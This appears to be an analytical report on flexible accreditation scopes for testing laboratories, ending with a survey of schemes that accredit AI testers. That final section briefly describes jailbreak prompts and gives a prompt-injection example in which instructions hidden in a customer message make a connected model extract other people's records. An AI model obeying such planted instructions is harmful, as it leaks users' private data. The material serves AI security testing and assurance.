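The method did not meet its criteria for the peaty soil, so the laboratory cannot issue an accredited report for it. EA requires the laboratory to find the cause and correct it. Meanwhile, the laboratory must tell the developer why it cannot issue an accredited report yet. If the problem is technical, the laboratory revises the procedure, perhaps by using a stronger solvent to release the pesticide from the peat, and validates it again.

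Sometimes the failure shows that the laboratory defined its flexible scope too broadly. If its method does not work on peat for any pesticide of this type, the laboratory may have to narrow the scope. In that case it must inform the accreditation body, which considers whether the wording of the published scope has to change.

A fault can also be discovered after a laboratory has issued its reports. In Italy, if the fault could affect results under the flexible scope, the laboratory must write to its customers and to Accredia within ten days. It must also extend its corrections to every area the fault might have affected. If the extraction step was faulty, for instance, it would have to recheck the other pesticides it extracts in the same way.

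### How an accreditation body decides to trust a laboratory

No assessor has seen the orchard method yet. The accreditation body has relied on a decision it made when the laboratory applied for a flexible scope. EA tells accreditation bodies to base that decision on risk. They consider how much flexibility the laboratory wants, how robust its process is, how complex the work is, what regulators expect and whether the technical staff are likely to stay. A laboratory with one experienced pesticide chemist may lose most of its competence when that person retires.

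The accreditation body's own unfamiliarity with an activity also counts as a risk. If UKAS has not assessed a particular kind of flexibility before, it may seek advice from inside or outside the organisation. If the flexibility includes an activity that UKAS has never accredited, it may use its separate process for developing new areas of accreditation. The first laboratory to apply in a new field will probably wait longer than one applying in an established field such as pesticide measurement.

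Before a laboratory is granted a flexible scope, EA expects accreditation bodies to examine real examples of the laboratory using its process, not just the written procedure. UKAS asks for these examples with the application, normally at least three months before the assessment, and interviews the people who manage the process. A laboratory with a fixed scope may have no examples yet, since it has never been allowed to add anything by itself. UKAS can then look at the changes it made by the ordinary route. For example, if the laboratory added six pesticides in recent years and UKAS never had to ask for more information or further work, that suggests the laboratory would have made the right decisions alone.

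A newcomer has no such history, and accreditation bodies differ in what they require before granting it flexibility. UKAS may grant a fixed scope first and then review several changes before adding the flexibility. BELAC normally accepts applications only from laboratories that already hold a fixed scope in the same general area of competence, though it allows exceptions for well-founded reasons. Accredia is stricter with testing laboratories, which must have held fixed accreditation for at least two years for methods that use the same technique on substances and materials within the flexibility they want. The two-year requirement applies again if a laboratory later wants to widen the flexibility or add a technique.

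Accredia requires testing laboratories to work under a fixed scope for a period before they can apply for a flexible one. Organisations that run proficiency tests may apply for a flexible scope immediately, because they continually need to offer new materials and properties.

### What assessors check afterwards

UKAS can examine the orchard method before its next visit. The laboratory must report new and modified methods to UKAS within a period the two have agreed. UKAS may ask for the records of the first activities the laboratory authorises under a new flexible scope. At any time between visits, it may also pick a method and request the evidence on its validation, staff competence and authorisation. Accredia may likewise check a laboratory's published List remotely at any time.

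Before each scheduled visit, UKAS asks the laboratory what it has done under the flexible scope since the last one. At the visit, assessors examine the records of some of those decisions. They may also watch staff carry out a test, or go back to earlier changes that nobody has reviewed. The amount of checking depends on risk and on how many changes the laboratory has made, and UKAS may add visits for a laboratory that makes many changes.

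BELAC is more specific about how assessors should choose. They consider an activity's technical complexity, how serious the consequences of poor work would be and how often the laboratory performs it. A pesticide test that decides whether people may live on an old orchard would have serious consequences if done badly, but the laboratory would rarely perform it if the developer is the only customer who ever asks for it. An assessor with time for five files out of sixty might reasonably leave it out.

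If testing for the new pesticide becomes routine, the laboratory can ask UKAS to add it to the published scope as a fixed entry. Assessors then review the method regularly as part of UKAS's four-year accreditation cycle. A method that stays on the List has no such place in the cycle, so assessors review it only if it is in their sample. The chance that a sample will catch a fault matters more the faster a laboratory's methods change.

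Staff may forget how to run a method that nobody uses. In Belgium, an activity becomes "dormant" if the laboratory has not performed it for a year, unless similar work keeps up the same skills. BELAC lets it remain accredited for up to two more years if the laboratory keeps the people and equipment ready and plans what it will check before starting again. The same rule applies to entries on a flexible scope's List.

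### Sanctions

When assessors find that a laboratory authorised a method it should not have, UKAS can suspend the flexibility for that activity, withdraw the flexible scope entirely or suspend all of the laboratory's accreditation. The choice depends on how serious the failure was, what consequences it had and how often it happened.

The laboratory must also write to every customer directly affected, explaining that the earlier reports were outside its scope of accreditation, how this happened and what further action may be needed. BELAC also requires the laboratory to revoke accredited reports if it had no right to claim accreditation for them. By then the developer may have sent the results to the Environment Agency and started building, so the customer bears much of the cost of the laboratory's mistake.

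SSAIB, a British certification body, has used a flexible scope for a fire alarm scheme. Its *Flexible scope* reproduces the wording SSAIB puts on such certificates to warn customers that it may withdraw the certificate "in the unlikely event" that UKAS decides SSAIB should not have granted it. Certificates are not test reports, but a soil report under a flexible scope carries a similar risk, and the only notice UKAS requires on the report is a statement that the result falls within the flexible scope.

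Under its genomics policy, UKAS will rescind a laboratory's flexible scope if records of changes and their validation are unavailable or incomplete. The laboratory may be able to return to a fixed scope, which names each disorder or gene variant and requires an application for every addition. To regain flexibility, it would have to apply again and show that it can manage the process. UKAS offers only a flexible scope for tests designed case by case to confirm unusual DNA findings, because a fixed list could not describe the tests in advance. A laboratory that cannot manage the flexibility therefore cannot be accredited for that work.

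### Approving the process instead of the method

A flexible scope moves the accreditation body's prior approval from each method to the process that the laboratory uses to validate methods.

The difference from a fixed scope is smaller in practice than this suggests, because fixed scopes also involve some trust. BELAC may extend a fixed scope without prior evaluation if the change is limited and closely related to accredited work, and then review it at the next visit. UKAS lets genomics laboratories introduce a slightly different DNA extraction kit and claim accreditation as soon as they have verified it themselves. Assessors also check only a sample of the work when they visit laboratories with fixed scopes. Under a flexible scope, a laboratory can repeatedly make changes that need full validation before the accreditation body has evaluated them.

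The main argument for flexible scope is still speed. BELAC mentions urgent situations and work that is rarely repeated. Flexible scope does not lower the technical standard, since clause 7.2 applies in full.

Assessors may also learn more from a file of twenty changes than from a single application to extend a fixed scope. The application contains one finished validation, which the laboratory prepared knowing that an assessor would read it. The file shows how the laboratory works when no assessor is about to check, including whether it ever rejected a method. If every validation in the file succeeded the first time, a good assessor would want to know why.

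The argument against skipping prior review is that laboratories often get validation wrong. *Validating Methods, Procedures, and Instructions for ISO/IEC 17025* (Long, 2016) reports a study by the Laboratory Accreditation Bureau of the faults found in its assessments. Assessors cited the section on methods and method validation more than any other. The study used the previous edition of the standard, in which that section also covered measurement uncertainty, so not every citation was for a failed validation. Still, the study suggests that prior review catches mistakes, some of which would otherwise reach customers.

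Under a flexible scope, disagreements over how much validation is enough also surface later. An assessor may think that two types of soil were too few for the orchard method, or that 70 per cent was too low a recovery to accept. Under a fixed scope, the laboratory would settle this by doing more tests before the developer saw a result. When the scope is flexible, the developer already has the report, and the assessor has to decide whether an arguable judgement was bad enough to justify withdrawing it. I expect assessors to be reluctant to do that.

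Late checking works best when the evidence is still useful at the time of the check. Two years later, an assessor can still see from the soil laboratory's file that it added 0.50 milligrams and found 0.46, and a chemist who knows pesticides can tell whether the laboratory tested the right soils. If the accreditation body is new to a field, its assessors may not know what a sound validation should contain, which would make it hard for them to judge the laboratory's process in advance or its records afterwards.

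## How have flexible scopes worked in other fields with fast-changing methods?

Anti-doping, medical and security laboratories have all used flexible scopes while testing for things that change within months, sometimes because somebody is trying to escape detection. Their rules are public, but there are few figures on how often a laboratory's own additions to its scope turned out to be wrong. The rules are therefore better evidence of what accreditation bodies consider safe than of how safe those practices have been.

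### Anti-doping laboratories

*An overview of how WADA labs receive accreditation* explains that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) issues its list of banned substances and methods every year. Athletes can turn to a new drug at any time between lists. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025), a laboratory that learns of a new doping substance must report it within sixty days. WADA must notify every laboratory as soon as it learns that athletes are using the substance.

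Anti-doping laboratories need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 as well as WADA's own accreditation. Under the edition of WADA's International Standard for Laboratories that takes effect on 1 January 2027, they can add a substance to an accredited procedure without the accreditation body's approval. They can also develop a new procedure if their scope already includes the technology. WADA wants them to adapt promptly to new drugs. Doping.nl, a Dutch collection of anti-doping documents, lists flexible scope among the important changes in the 2021 edition, which applies until then.

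The Standards Council of Canada (2024) has issued a flexible scope to an anti-doping laboratory. One entry is "Quantitative Confirmation of Threshold Substances in urine by LC-MS". Threshold substances are drugs prohibited only above a set concentration. LC-MS (liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry) separates the components of a sample and identifies them by mass. The entry doesn't list specific drugs, but the laboratory provides its list of individual methods and substances on request.

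WADA's rules are stricter about techniques than ILAC's guideline. If a procedure is new to anti-doping, WADA must first approve it as fit for purpose, for example after consulting experts or running a comparison between laboratories. Each laboratory then needs its accreditation body to extend its scope. Laboratories must always apply for an extension for procedures that WADA classes as specific to anti-doping, even if their scope already includes the technique.

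A laboratory needs some of a new drug to validate a test for it, and a designer steroid may not be on sale anywhere. WADA makes research a condition of accreditation, and its examples of that research include synthesising substances that nobody sells and preparing biological reference samples. Laboratories can also work with WADA to produce and distribute new reference materials, so that each laboratory doesn't have to make its own.

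WADA checks the laboratories' results through its External Quality Assessment Scheme, a form of proficiency testing. Some of the samples are blind. According to AIMS, an association of sports federations, the laboratory knows that a blind sample came from WADA's supplier but not what it contains. A laboratory must analyse at least 15 blind samples before WADA will accredit it, normally reporting the results within seven days of opening them. Once accredited, it takes part in the scheme continuously, and for the first year it needs a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports a positive result.

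This scheme can be slow to check drugs that a laboratory adds under a flexible scope. Each round tests laboratories only on the drugs WADA has put in the samples, so a drug added last month may not come up for some time.

The accreditation body's assessors see the additions at their later visits, and at least one member of the team must have trained in WADA's standard. WADA expects a summary of the team's report and carries out its own assessments, occasionally without notice. Laboratories must also analyse at least 3,000 samples a year, which helps staff stay in practice.

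Accreditation also limits what an accused athlete can challenge. If a procedure is in the laboratory's scope, fixed or flexible, WADA treats it as fit for purpose, and the laboratory does not have to show any third party its validation records or proficiency results to support a finding. For a drug added under a flexible scope, this could mean that neither an assessor nor the athlete's expert has read the validation when the case is heard. In exceptional circumstances a laboratory may use a validated method that is not yet in its scope, after informing WADA, but it may then have to produce those records. Treating accredited procedures as fit for purpose spares laboratories from defending the same method in every case, but it relies heavily on the accreditation body's original decision to trust the laboratory.

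### Medical laboratories

Medical laboratories change their tests so often that EA's *Description of scopes of accreditation for medical laboratories* (2022) favours flexible scopes for them. In *Flexible scope for ISO 15189 accreditation* (ISO 15189 is the standard for medical laboratories), Thelen, Vanstapel and colleagues reported that most European countries used only fixed scopes. This was partly out of inertia and partly out of fear that loose wording would make laboratories look more competent than they were.

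The Netherlands had the opposite problem. Scopes under its older national system were so loose that the accreditation body and the professional societies had to tighten them. In 2013 they agreed on new wording for use from 2014. Each entry pairs a medical field with a technical principle. A laboratory accredited for endocrinology by mass spectrometry and for haemoglobin disorders by liquid chromatography must notify the accreditation body before adding haemoglobin disorders by mass spectrometry, even though it already works in the field and uses the technique. UKAS is more flexible with research laboratories and accepts new combinations of parts it has already assessed.

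The pairing also helps the accreditation body choose its assessors. Thelen and colleagues warned that if a scope is too vague, the accreditation body may send an assessor who cannot judge all the tests it covers. The Dutch wording had to be specific enough to show which expertise an assessor would need. Thelen and colleagues also wanted laboratories to report every change between visits. They are laboratory professionals who favour flexible scopes, and their position paper describes how the parties reached agreement but gives no data on errors or time saved.

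The coronavirus pandemic put accreditation under more pressure because laboratories in 2020 had to test for a virus that nobody had known about a year earlier. Most used PCR, a technique for copying genetic material that was already routine in microbiology, so only the target was new.

Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, applied flexible scopes to SARS-CoV-2 testing in the usual way. Under its *Notification on accreditation for SARS-CoV-2 testing* (2021), a medical laboratory whose flexible scope already covered microbiology and PCR told INAB when it was ready to report accredited results. Assessors would check its records and watch the test at the next surveillance visit. A laboratory with a fixed scope needed an on-site assessment before it could report accredited results.

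INAB imposed the same technical conditions on both. The laboratory had to use a commercial kit with a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements), have the manufacturer's validation available, and then carry out its own verification. Before claiming accreditation, it also needed at least one successful result from a proficiency testing scheme, in which an outside organisation checks laboratories' results. INAB sometimes accepts a less formal comparison between laboratories when no scheme exists, but it refused to do so for this virus.

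These conditions removed much of the difficulty, because the manufacturer had already validated the test and the laboratory only had to verify it. INAB excludes PCR methods that laboratories develop themselves from flexible scopes, so the Irish case is not evidence that a laboratory could safely have designed a new test for the virus under one.

In the United Kingdom, accredited laboratories applied to extend their scope to COVID-19 testing. UKAS provided a special form in its *Guidance on application for accreditation to include COVID-19 testing* (2020) and set up a fast-track process. Quality World (2020) reported that testing still had to start before accreditation was in place. In May 2020, the government offered a free test to anyone with symptoms. UKAS granted the first fast-track accreditations in June, to a hospital trust and to the Metropolitan Police, which was testing its own staff.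 By the time Lab News' *COVID-19* appeared, UKAS had carried out over 80 assessments and accredited over 30 laboratories.

UKAS's *Deadline for Private Providers of COVID-19 Testing and Sampling* (2021) gave private providers an extended deadline to obtain accreditation, which was 31 August 2021 or six months after they completed the second stage of UKAS's appraisal, whichever was later. Many of these providers were new to accreditation, so a flexible scope would not have helped them.

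A flexible scope might have helped an established British laboratory. The Biomedical Scientist's *Maintain and extend accreditation* gives new antibody and antigen tests on an already accredited technique as an example of what such a scope can cover. The Irish and British figures cannot be used to compare speed, because INAB's notification does not include waiting times or the number of laboratories that used the flexible route. The only clear saving is that an Irish laboratory with a flexible scope did not have to wait for a visit.

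### Security evaluation laboratories

Security evaluation laboratories test whether products such as smart cards and network equipment resist attack, and they have to keep up as attackers find new techniques. In the European Union they work under the EUCC certification scheme, which relies on the Common Criteria, an international standard for stating and checking a product's security requirements. *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, contains the rules for accrediting these laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025. The rules apply to accreditations issued or reviewed after 8 July 2025.

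France's accreditation body, Cofrac, has a model flexible scope for this work with two levels, in Cofrac's *Nomenclature et expression des lignes de portée d’accréditation pour les essais* (2024). The general level fixes the object, the characteristic and the principle of the method. For attacks on a finished product, the principle is functional testing, vulnerability analysis and robustness testing. At the detailed level, the laboratory fills in the technologies it can test and the methods and tools it uses. The attack techniques at this level include:

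- fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it breaks
- running publicly known exploits and writing basic new ones
- measuring a chip's power consumption to work out what it is doing
- disturbing a chip with light or a brief change in its power supply

Cofrac calls this kind of scope FLEX3 and also uses it in chemistry. Cofrac's *Exemple d'expressions de portées en fonction du profil de flexibilité* (2017) includes a FLEX3 scope for organic compounds in fresh water, where the principle is an extraction followed by a named instrumental technique. In the security scope, the principle is an activity, such as analysing vulnerabilities, which is much broader. OLAS defines a measurement principle as a physical, chemical or biological phenomenon, which would be hard to apply to fuzzing. Cofrac avoids this problem by describing what the tester does.

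The Common Criteria and their evaluation methodology stay the same while the attacks change. Under *Exigences spécifiques pour les essais en vue de l’évaluation de la cybersécurité*, Cofrac's requirements for the EU scheme, a laboratory may use standard methods, adapt them or develop its own, but it must validate adapted and in-house methods in pilot projects. It must also record the version of all software it uses in an evaluation and be able to prove that its tools work correctly without interfering with the test. The requirements do not mention proficiency tests or reference products, although the general rules of ISO/IEC 17025 on checking results still apply.

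The assessment team must include at least one assessor who knows the Common Criteria and one who has mastered a technical skill that the laboratory claims. In Spain, the assessment report must list the types of technology and evaluation technique in which the laboratory has proved its competence (Porres, 2024, *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents*). Porres, who works for the Spanish accreditation body, also reports that several documents set requirements on the same point, in an order that does not suit an assessment, so the Spanish team wrote its own checklist.

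The certification body that uses the laboratory's evaluations does much of the outside checking. It tells Cofrac about any failings it notices, and Cofrac may then order an additional assessment. France's older national scheme involves even closer supervision. Under Cofrac's *Exigences spécifiques pour les essais en vue de l’évaluation de la sécurité*, the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, approves in-house methods, supervises evaluations and validates the laboratories' reports. It can refuse a certification request if it thinks the laboratory lacks the necessary skills. Laboratories keep their technical reports for ten years.

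Under the EU scheme, Cofrac accredits laboratories for only the two lowest of the five levels of vulnerability analysis. ANSSI assesses their competence for the three higher levels when it decides whether to authorise them. This division probably makes it easier for Cofrac to offer so much flexibility, because a separate body with its own specialists checks that laboratories can handle the most demanding attacks.

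### When an accredited laboratory got it wrong

Since March 2015 it has been an offence in England and Wales to drive with more than a set amount of certain drugs in the blood. Prosecutors need a laboratory to show that the concentration is over the limit. UKAS accredited one laboratory, Synlab, for these tests in December 2018, and it began testing in April 2019 as a subcontractor to Key Forensic Services. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* (2024) describes what went wrong.

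In June 2019 UKAS assessors found that Synlab was not fully following its own processes for duplicate analyses and quality control samples, and Synlab voluntarily suspended its accreditation. An independent consultant then judged its methods valid in theory, and UKAS reinstated the accreditation in August with a reduced scope. UKAS did its next surveillance assessment in July 2020, remotely because of the pandemic, and did not look at the drug-driving work. Four months later an expert working for the defence noticed problems in a batch of samples.

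By then Synlab had done this work for more than a year and a half. It analysed 4,255 samples in all and reported 1,778 as over the limit. In January 2023 the police chiefs' council announced the withdrawal of all 1,778 results, and UKAS withdrew the accreditation retroactively for the whole period. Key could retest only 97 samples and confirmed 15 as over the limit. The drugs in the other 82 had probably degraded in storage, so the retests do not show how many original results were wrong.

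A scientific reviewer commissioned by the Forensic Science Regulator traced much of the trouble to the method for measuring THC, the main active substance in cannabis. The method had worked satisfactorily in its initial validation but was not robust enough for some of the casework. The laboratory's early written procedures lacked detail, and its results in external proficiency tests did not give the reviewer full confidence in its casework. Key had sent Synlab blind samples containing added drugs, which exposed inconsistent acceptance criteria, but Synlab attributed the inconsistency to one member of staff. None of the reviews raised concerns that anyone had improperly manipulated the data.

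The review does not mention a flexible scope, and UKAS had accredited the method before Synlab used it on real cases, so prior approval did not prevent the problem. But under a flexible scope, an assessor who read the same validation afterwards would probably have thought it sound too. The fault was discovered when somebody with a reason to doubt one result examined the data behind it.

UKAS was developing new toxicology guidance while it assessed whether Synlab could regain its accreditation, which made the recovery harder and created a perception of "changing goalposts". The Forensic Science Regulator has since decided to set more prescriptive requirements and to arrange proficiency testing across all the laboratories that do this work. The scientific reviewer wanted this testing every month or every three months, and suggested double-blind samples, which a laboratory cannot tell apart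 from casework.

A different kind of problem arose earlier at Randox Testing Services, which discovered alleged manipulation of quality data at its Manchester laboratory in January 2017 and reported it to the police. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC, 2017) identified more than 10,000 cases that the manipulation might have affected. According to the company's *RTS Update on the Manchester Incident*, numerous UKAS inspections had found nothing untoward while it was apparently going on. The police later decided to take no further action against seven suspects (Forensic Science Regulator, *Suspected data manipulation at Randox Testing Services and Trimega Laboratories*, 2024). The type of scope makes little difference to this risk, because under either type assessors depend heavily on records that the laboratory produced.

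### Conditions for success

The flexible arrangements in these fields keep the technique fixed and let the target change. Anti-doping laboratories add drugs to procedures based on mass spectrometry, and Irish hospitals used PCR on a new virus. Security laboratories have more freedom because they may write their own attacks, but their evaluation methodology stays the same. When a technique is new to the field, accreditation bodies or specialist agencies want to review it first.

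Laboratories also need something to validate against that does not depend on their own judgement, such as a sample containing a known amount of a drug or a manufacturer's validated kit. Security laboratories rely on pilot projects, which are the weakest substitute because the product being tested may have vulnerabilities that nobody knows about. That may be why the French authorities supervise the work so closely.

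The third condition is comparison with results from outside the laboratory. INAB required a successful proficiency result before a laboratory could claim accreditation, and WADA keeps sending samples. Synlab's case shows that taking part in proficiency tests is not enough if the rounds are too infrequent or too unlike real work. EA (2021) asks accreditation bodies to consider how often a laboratory takes part and how much of its scope the tests cover.

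A new field may have too few laboratories for a proper proficiency testing scheme. EA counts a comparison organised by and among seven or fewer laboratories as small. Its *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons*, revised in April 2026, are for assessors deciding whether such a comparison is good enough. A handful of laboratories can therefore still provide outside evidence, although their results will also agree if they all make the same mistake.

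## Has anyone accredited AI testers, and for which methods?

By December 2026 several organisations were accrediting firms that test AI, though they used the term differently. A foundation in Singapore accredits firms for particular testing skills. South Korea's national accreditation body has accredited laboratories for a published method of measuring how well a model sorts things into categories. CREST, a cybersecurity association, accredits firms that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. An evaluator that tests new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, would not fit easily into any of these schemes.

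### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore's scheme comes closest to accrediting AI evaluators in general. It launched on 14 October 2026 with five firms, which CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* lists as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five, along with Advai and Ernst & Young, had expressed interest when the government announced the scheme in May, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

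The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme, is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media industries. The foundation started the programme because businesses looking for an outside tester had no clear definition of a qualified one. The programme is for companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications (products built on a model, such as a bank's chatbot), not for evaluators of the underlying models.

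The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a page published before the launch, describes what applicants must show. In the technical part of the assessment, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications based on large language models. The kit dates from January 2026 and covers five main risks, the tests to run for each, and how to interpret the results. The firm must also have a relevant track record, sound finances, the capacity to do the work and a commitment to doing business in Singapore, and its declared business scope must match its actual capabilities. Applicants pay no fees.

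These criteria only partly overlap with ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a laboratory to validate its own methods but not to do business in a particular country. In Singapore, "validating" refers to the foundation checking a firm's claim about the services it offers. The foundation expects clear evidence and reasonable proof for a firm's findings, but its published criteria do not say how a firm should show that a test it wrote itself is fit for purpose.

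Accreditation applies to a specific, documented scope and set of risks. CNA reported that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said at the launch that accreditation did not mean "that one firm can test everything". A firm might be accredited to test whether a chatbot reveals confidential information, for example, but not whether it treats job applicants fairly. The AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe.

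It is unclear how the programme treats revised methods. In its notes for buyers, the foundation says that the assessment captures the agreed scope of testing at the time of evaluation and that "Post-assessment changes and updates are not covered." This could refer to the foundation's assessment of the testing firm, in which case accreditation would not cover tests the firm rewrote afterwards. It more likely refers to the firm's assessment of a customer's AI system, because the neighbouring note concerns risks that arise when a customer deploys a system. On that reading, the foundation has published no rule on revised methods. Neither reading gives a firm the explicit permission to change its methods that a flexible scope would.

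Firms will need to change their methods often. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts (inputs meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) against a client's system. Leung considered this a useful start but not enough, because a proper test has to fit the application, its connected tools and data, and the threats it faces. A firm that follows this advice writes a partly new test for every client. UKAS's research and development laboratories work in much the same way, so UKAS assesses their general process for developing methods. The foundation may also look at a firm's process, but it has not said so.

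The programme deals with change mainly by limiting accreditation to 12 months. To renew, a firm has to apply again, show that it is still competent and meet any criteria the foundation has updated. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*, a Chinese-language report on the launch, also explains the one-year limit this way, saying that regular review should keep the standards up to date with AI. The guidelines are changing as well. On the day of the launch, IMDA published a separate starter kit for testing AI agents, which Ng called a "living document". Annual renewal keeps an accreditation from becoming badly out of date, but it does little for a firm that rewrites its tests several times between renewals.

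### How the foundation differs from a national accreditation body

Singapore's programme is outside the international system in which accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. The foundation's account of the programme doesn't mention ISO/IEC 17011, ISO/IEC 17025, peer evaluation or recognition abroad. A buyer in Germany may still find the accreditation informative, but no recognition agreement requires anyone there to treat it as equivalent to a German one.

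The Korea Laboratory Accreditation Scheme (KOLAS), South Korea's accreditation body, is part of a government agency that operates accreditation under the country's Framework Act on National Standards and ISO/IEC 17011, and takes part in the international accreditation organisations. It accredits testing laboratories against the Korean version of ISO/IEC 17025, according to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*.

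The foundation also has a different purpose, which is to build up a supply of competent testers, and it offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers. This is a reasonable way to develop a young market, but the foundation then promotes the same firms it judges. It does not earn fees from them, so it has one less commercial reason to be lenient.

These differences do not make Singapore's assessments worse. An accreditation body new to AI might know less about jailbreaks than the AI Verify Foundation, which ran a pilot in 2025 that paired specialist testers with companies using generative AI. The foundation reports that more than 30 organisations took part. But the programme lacks an outside check on the assessor, and rules on changed methods as detailed as those in European accreditation.

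### Korean laboratories and a published method

South Korea has accredited AI testing in the strict sense, for a narrow task. In late 2024 a research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its KOLAS scope, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. The institute had tested software under KOLAS accreditation since 2016, and its scope now covered 22 international standards. It became the first laboratory in the country's south-east able to issue accredited reports under an international AI standard.

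ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO, 2022) is a technical specification for measuring the performance of classifiers, which are models that put each item into a category. Suppose a laboratory tests a classifier that finds flaws in photographs of welds, using 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a flaw. The model flags 90 photographs, 80 of them correctly. It has found 80 per cent of the flaws, and 89 per cent of its warnings are correct. It classifies 97 per cent of all the photographs correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would score 90 per cent on that measure. A published method is useful because laboratories that follow it measure and report such results in the same way.

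This is much easier to accredit than a test of whether a model can break into a computer system. Every photograph has a known answer, and the laboratory does not need to build a scaffold or draw out the model's best performance. Since the method comes from a published standard, the laboratory mostly has to verify it, not validate it. The Korean scope therefore shows that an accreditation body can accredit a laboratory that tests an AI model, but not how it would judge a suite that the evaluator wrote itself.

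Even this method is changing. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2022 specification in 2025, but lists it as due for revision. The draft replacement, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, also covers regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation, according to ISO. A laboratory whose fixed scope names the 2022 edition would need to be assessed on the new one. A laboratory with a modest flexible scope could probably adopt the revised classification method on its own, but the other tasks might count as new competence.

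Korea also has a separate, looser arrangement. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy and the Korea Testing Laboratory set up a forum for certifying industrial AI in 2022. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Designated as International Industrial* reported that in July 2025 the forum designated seven more organisations to carry out its tests. The Busan institute was one of them, designated to test classification performance and the quality of AI systems, again under named ISO/IEC documents. An operations committee reviewed the organisations, so this designation is a different status from the institute's KOLAS accreditation.

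### CREST and the security testers

CREST is a not-for-profit association that sets standards for cybersecurity firms and accredits them. On 25 August 2026 it launched a standard called Security Testing of AI, for firms that test systems built on generative AI. Its assessments cover a firm's expertise, staff, testing methods, tools and quality controls, how it identifies AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

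The tests must cover the whole system as well as the model, so CREST includes prompts, data sources, tools and other software that the model's output affects. If a company connects a language model to its customer database, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in a customer's message and use the model to extract other people's records. This could happen even when the model behaves as designed, if the database connection gives it far too much access.

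To be accredited by CREST for AI testing, a firm must already hold its accreditation for penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's systems with permission, or apply for both together. Some national policies similarly say that a laboratory should hold a fixed scope before it seeks a flexible one. In both cases, the assessor starts from known competence in a related activity. CREST assesses how firms work and does not prescribe a fixed set of attacks, which should suit a field where attacks change constantly. Tarre reports no rule on how far a firm may change its methods between assessments.

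This standard is separate from another that CREST introduced in July 2026, for firms that use AI to do their penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) names the first ten firms accredited under it. That accreditation concerns whether firms use AI responsibly in their own work, so it is not evidence that they can test anyone else's AI.

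### Certificates for management systems

The AI accreditation that national bodies have promoted most is for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to run part of its business. In September 2025, seven certification bodies, including BSI and LRQA, were close to accreditation by UKAS, and 12 more were in a second group (UKAS, 2025). UKAS was observing their audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India.

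These accreditations cover audits of management systems, not test methods. An evaluator could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its scoring software counts a failed attack as a success whenever the model prints the word "flag". The certification auditor would check whether the evaluator had assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks and reviewed its performance. The auditor might notice the fault, but would have no duty to rerun the test or decide whether its score measured hacking ability. An assessor working to ISO/IEC 17025 would ask for the validation file, which should show that someone tested the scorer on attacks with known outcomes.

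Other accreditations in the field also cover activities other than testing models. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited a laboratory at the chip company Nvidia as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020, and in June 2025 widened its scope to include standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural technology (ANAB, 2025). Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the Dutch national accreditation body accredited DEKRA, a testing and certification company, to assess three categories of biometric AI against the EU's AI Act. The article also describes a new BSI service that tests whether chatbots and similar applications give correct and consistent answers. BSI's reputation and its accreditations for other work do not show that the chatbot tests are accredited.

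Accreditation bodies are also dealing with the use of AI by organisations they already accredit. DAkkS and UKAS published a joint bulletin on this, which DAkkS says adds no new requirements.

### Why the British government thought accreditation was premature

In September 2025 the British government considered using accreditation to raise the quality of AI assurance (testing, auditing and otherwise checking AI systems), but decided that the market was not mature enough. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies providing AI assurance and estimated that the market added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. But the quality of their services was unclear, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

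The department gave two main reasons for its doubts about accreditation. Firms offered such varied services that it would be hard to write general requirements for all of them, and there were few technical standards for accredited work to rely on. It thought certifying the firms' management systems was probably more feasible in the near term. It chose to start with the profession, by setting up a consortium to develop a skills framework and, eventually, certification or registration for individuals.

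Accreditation does not need one set of requirements for every service, so the objection about variety is weaker than it looks. A scope can be as narrow as cadmium in jam, and Singapore's programme, launched 13 months later, recognises firms only for specific skills. The lack of standards is a more serious problem. A laboratory can in principle obtain accreditation for an in-house method, but without a published standard to consult, an assessor has less basis for judging whether the method was validated thoroughly enough.

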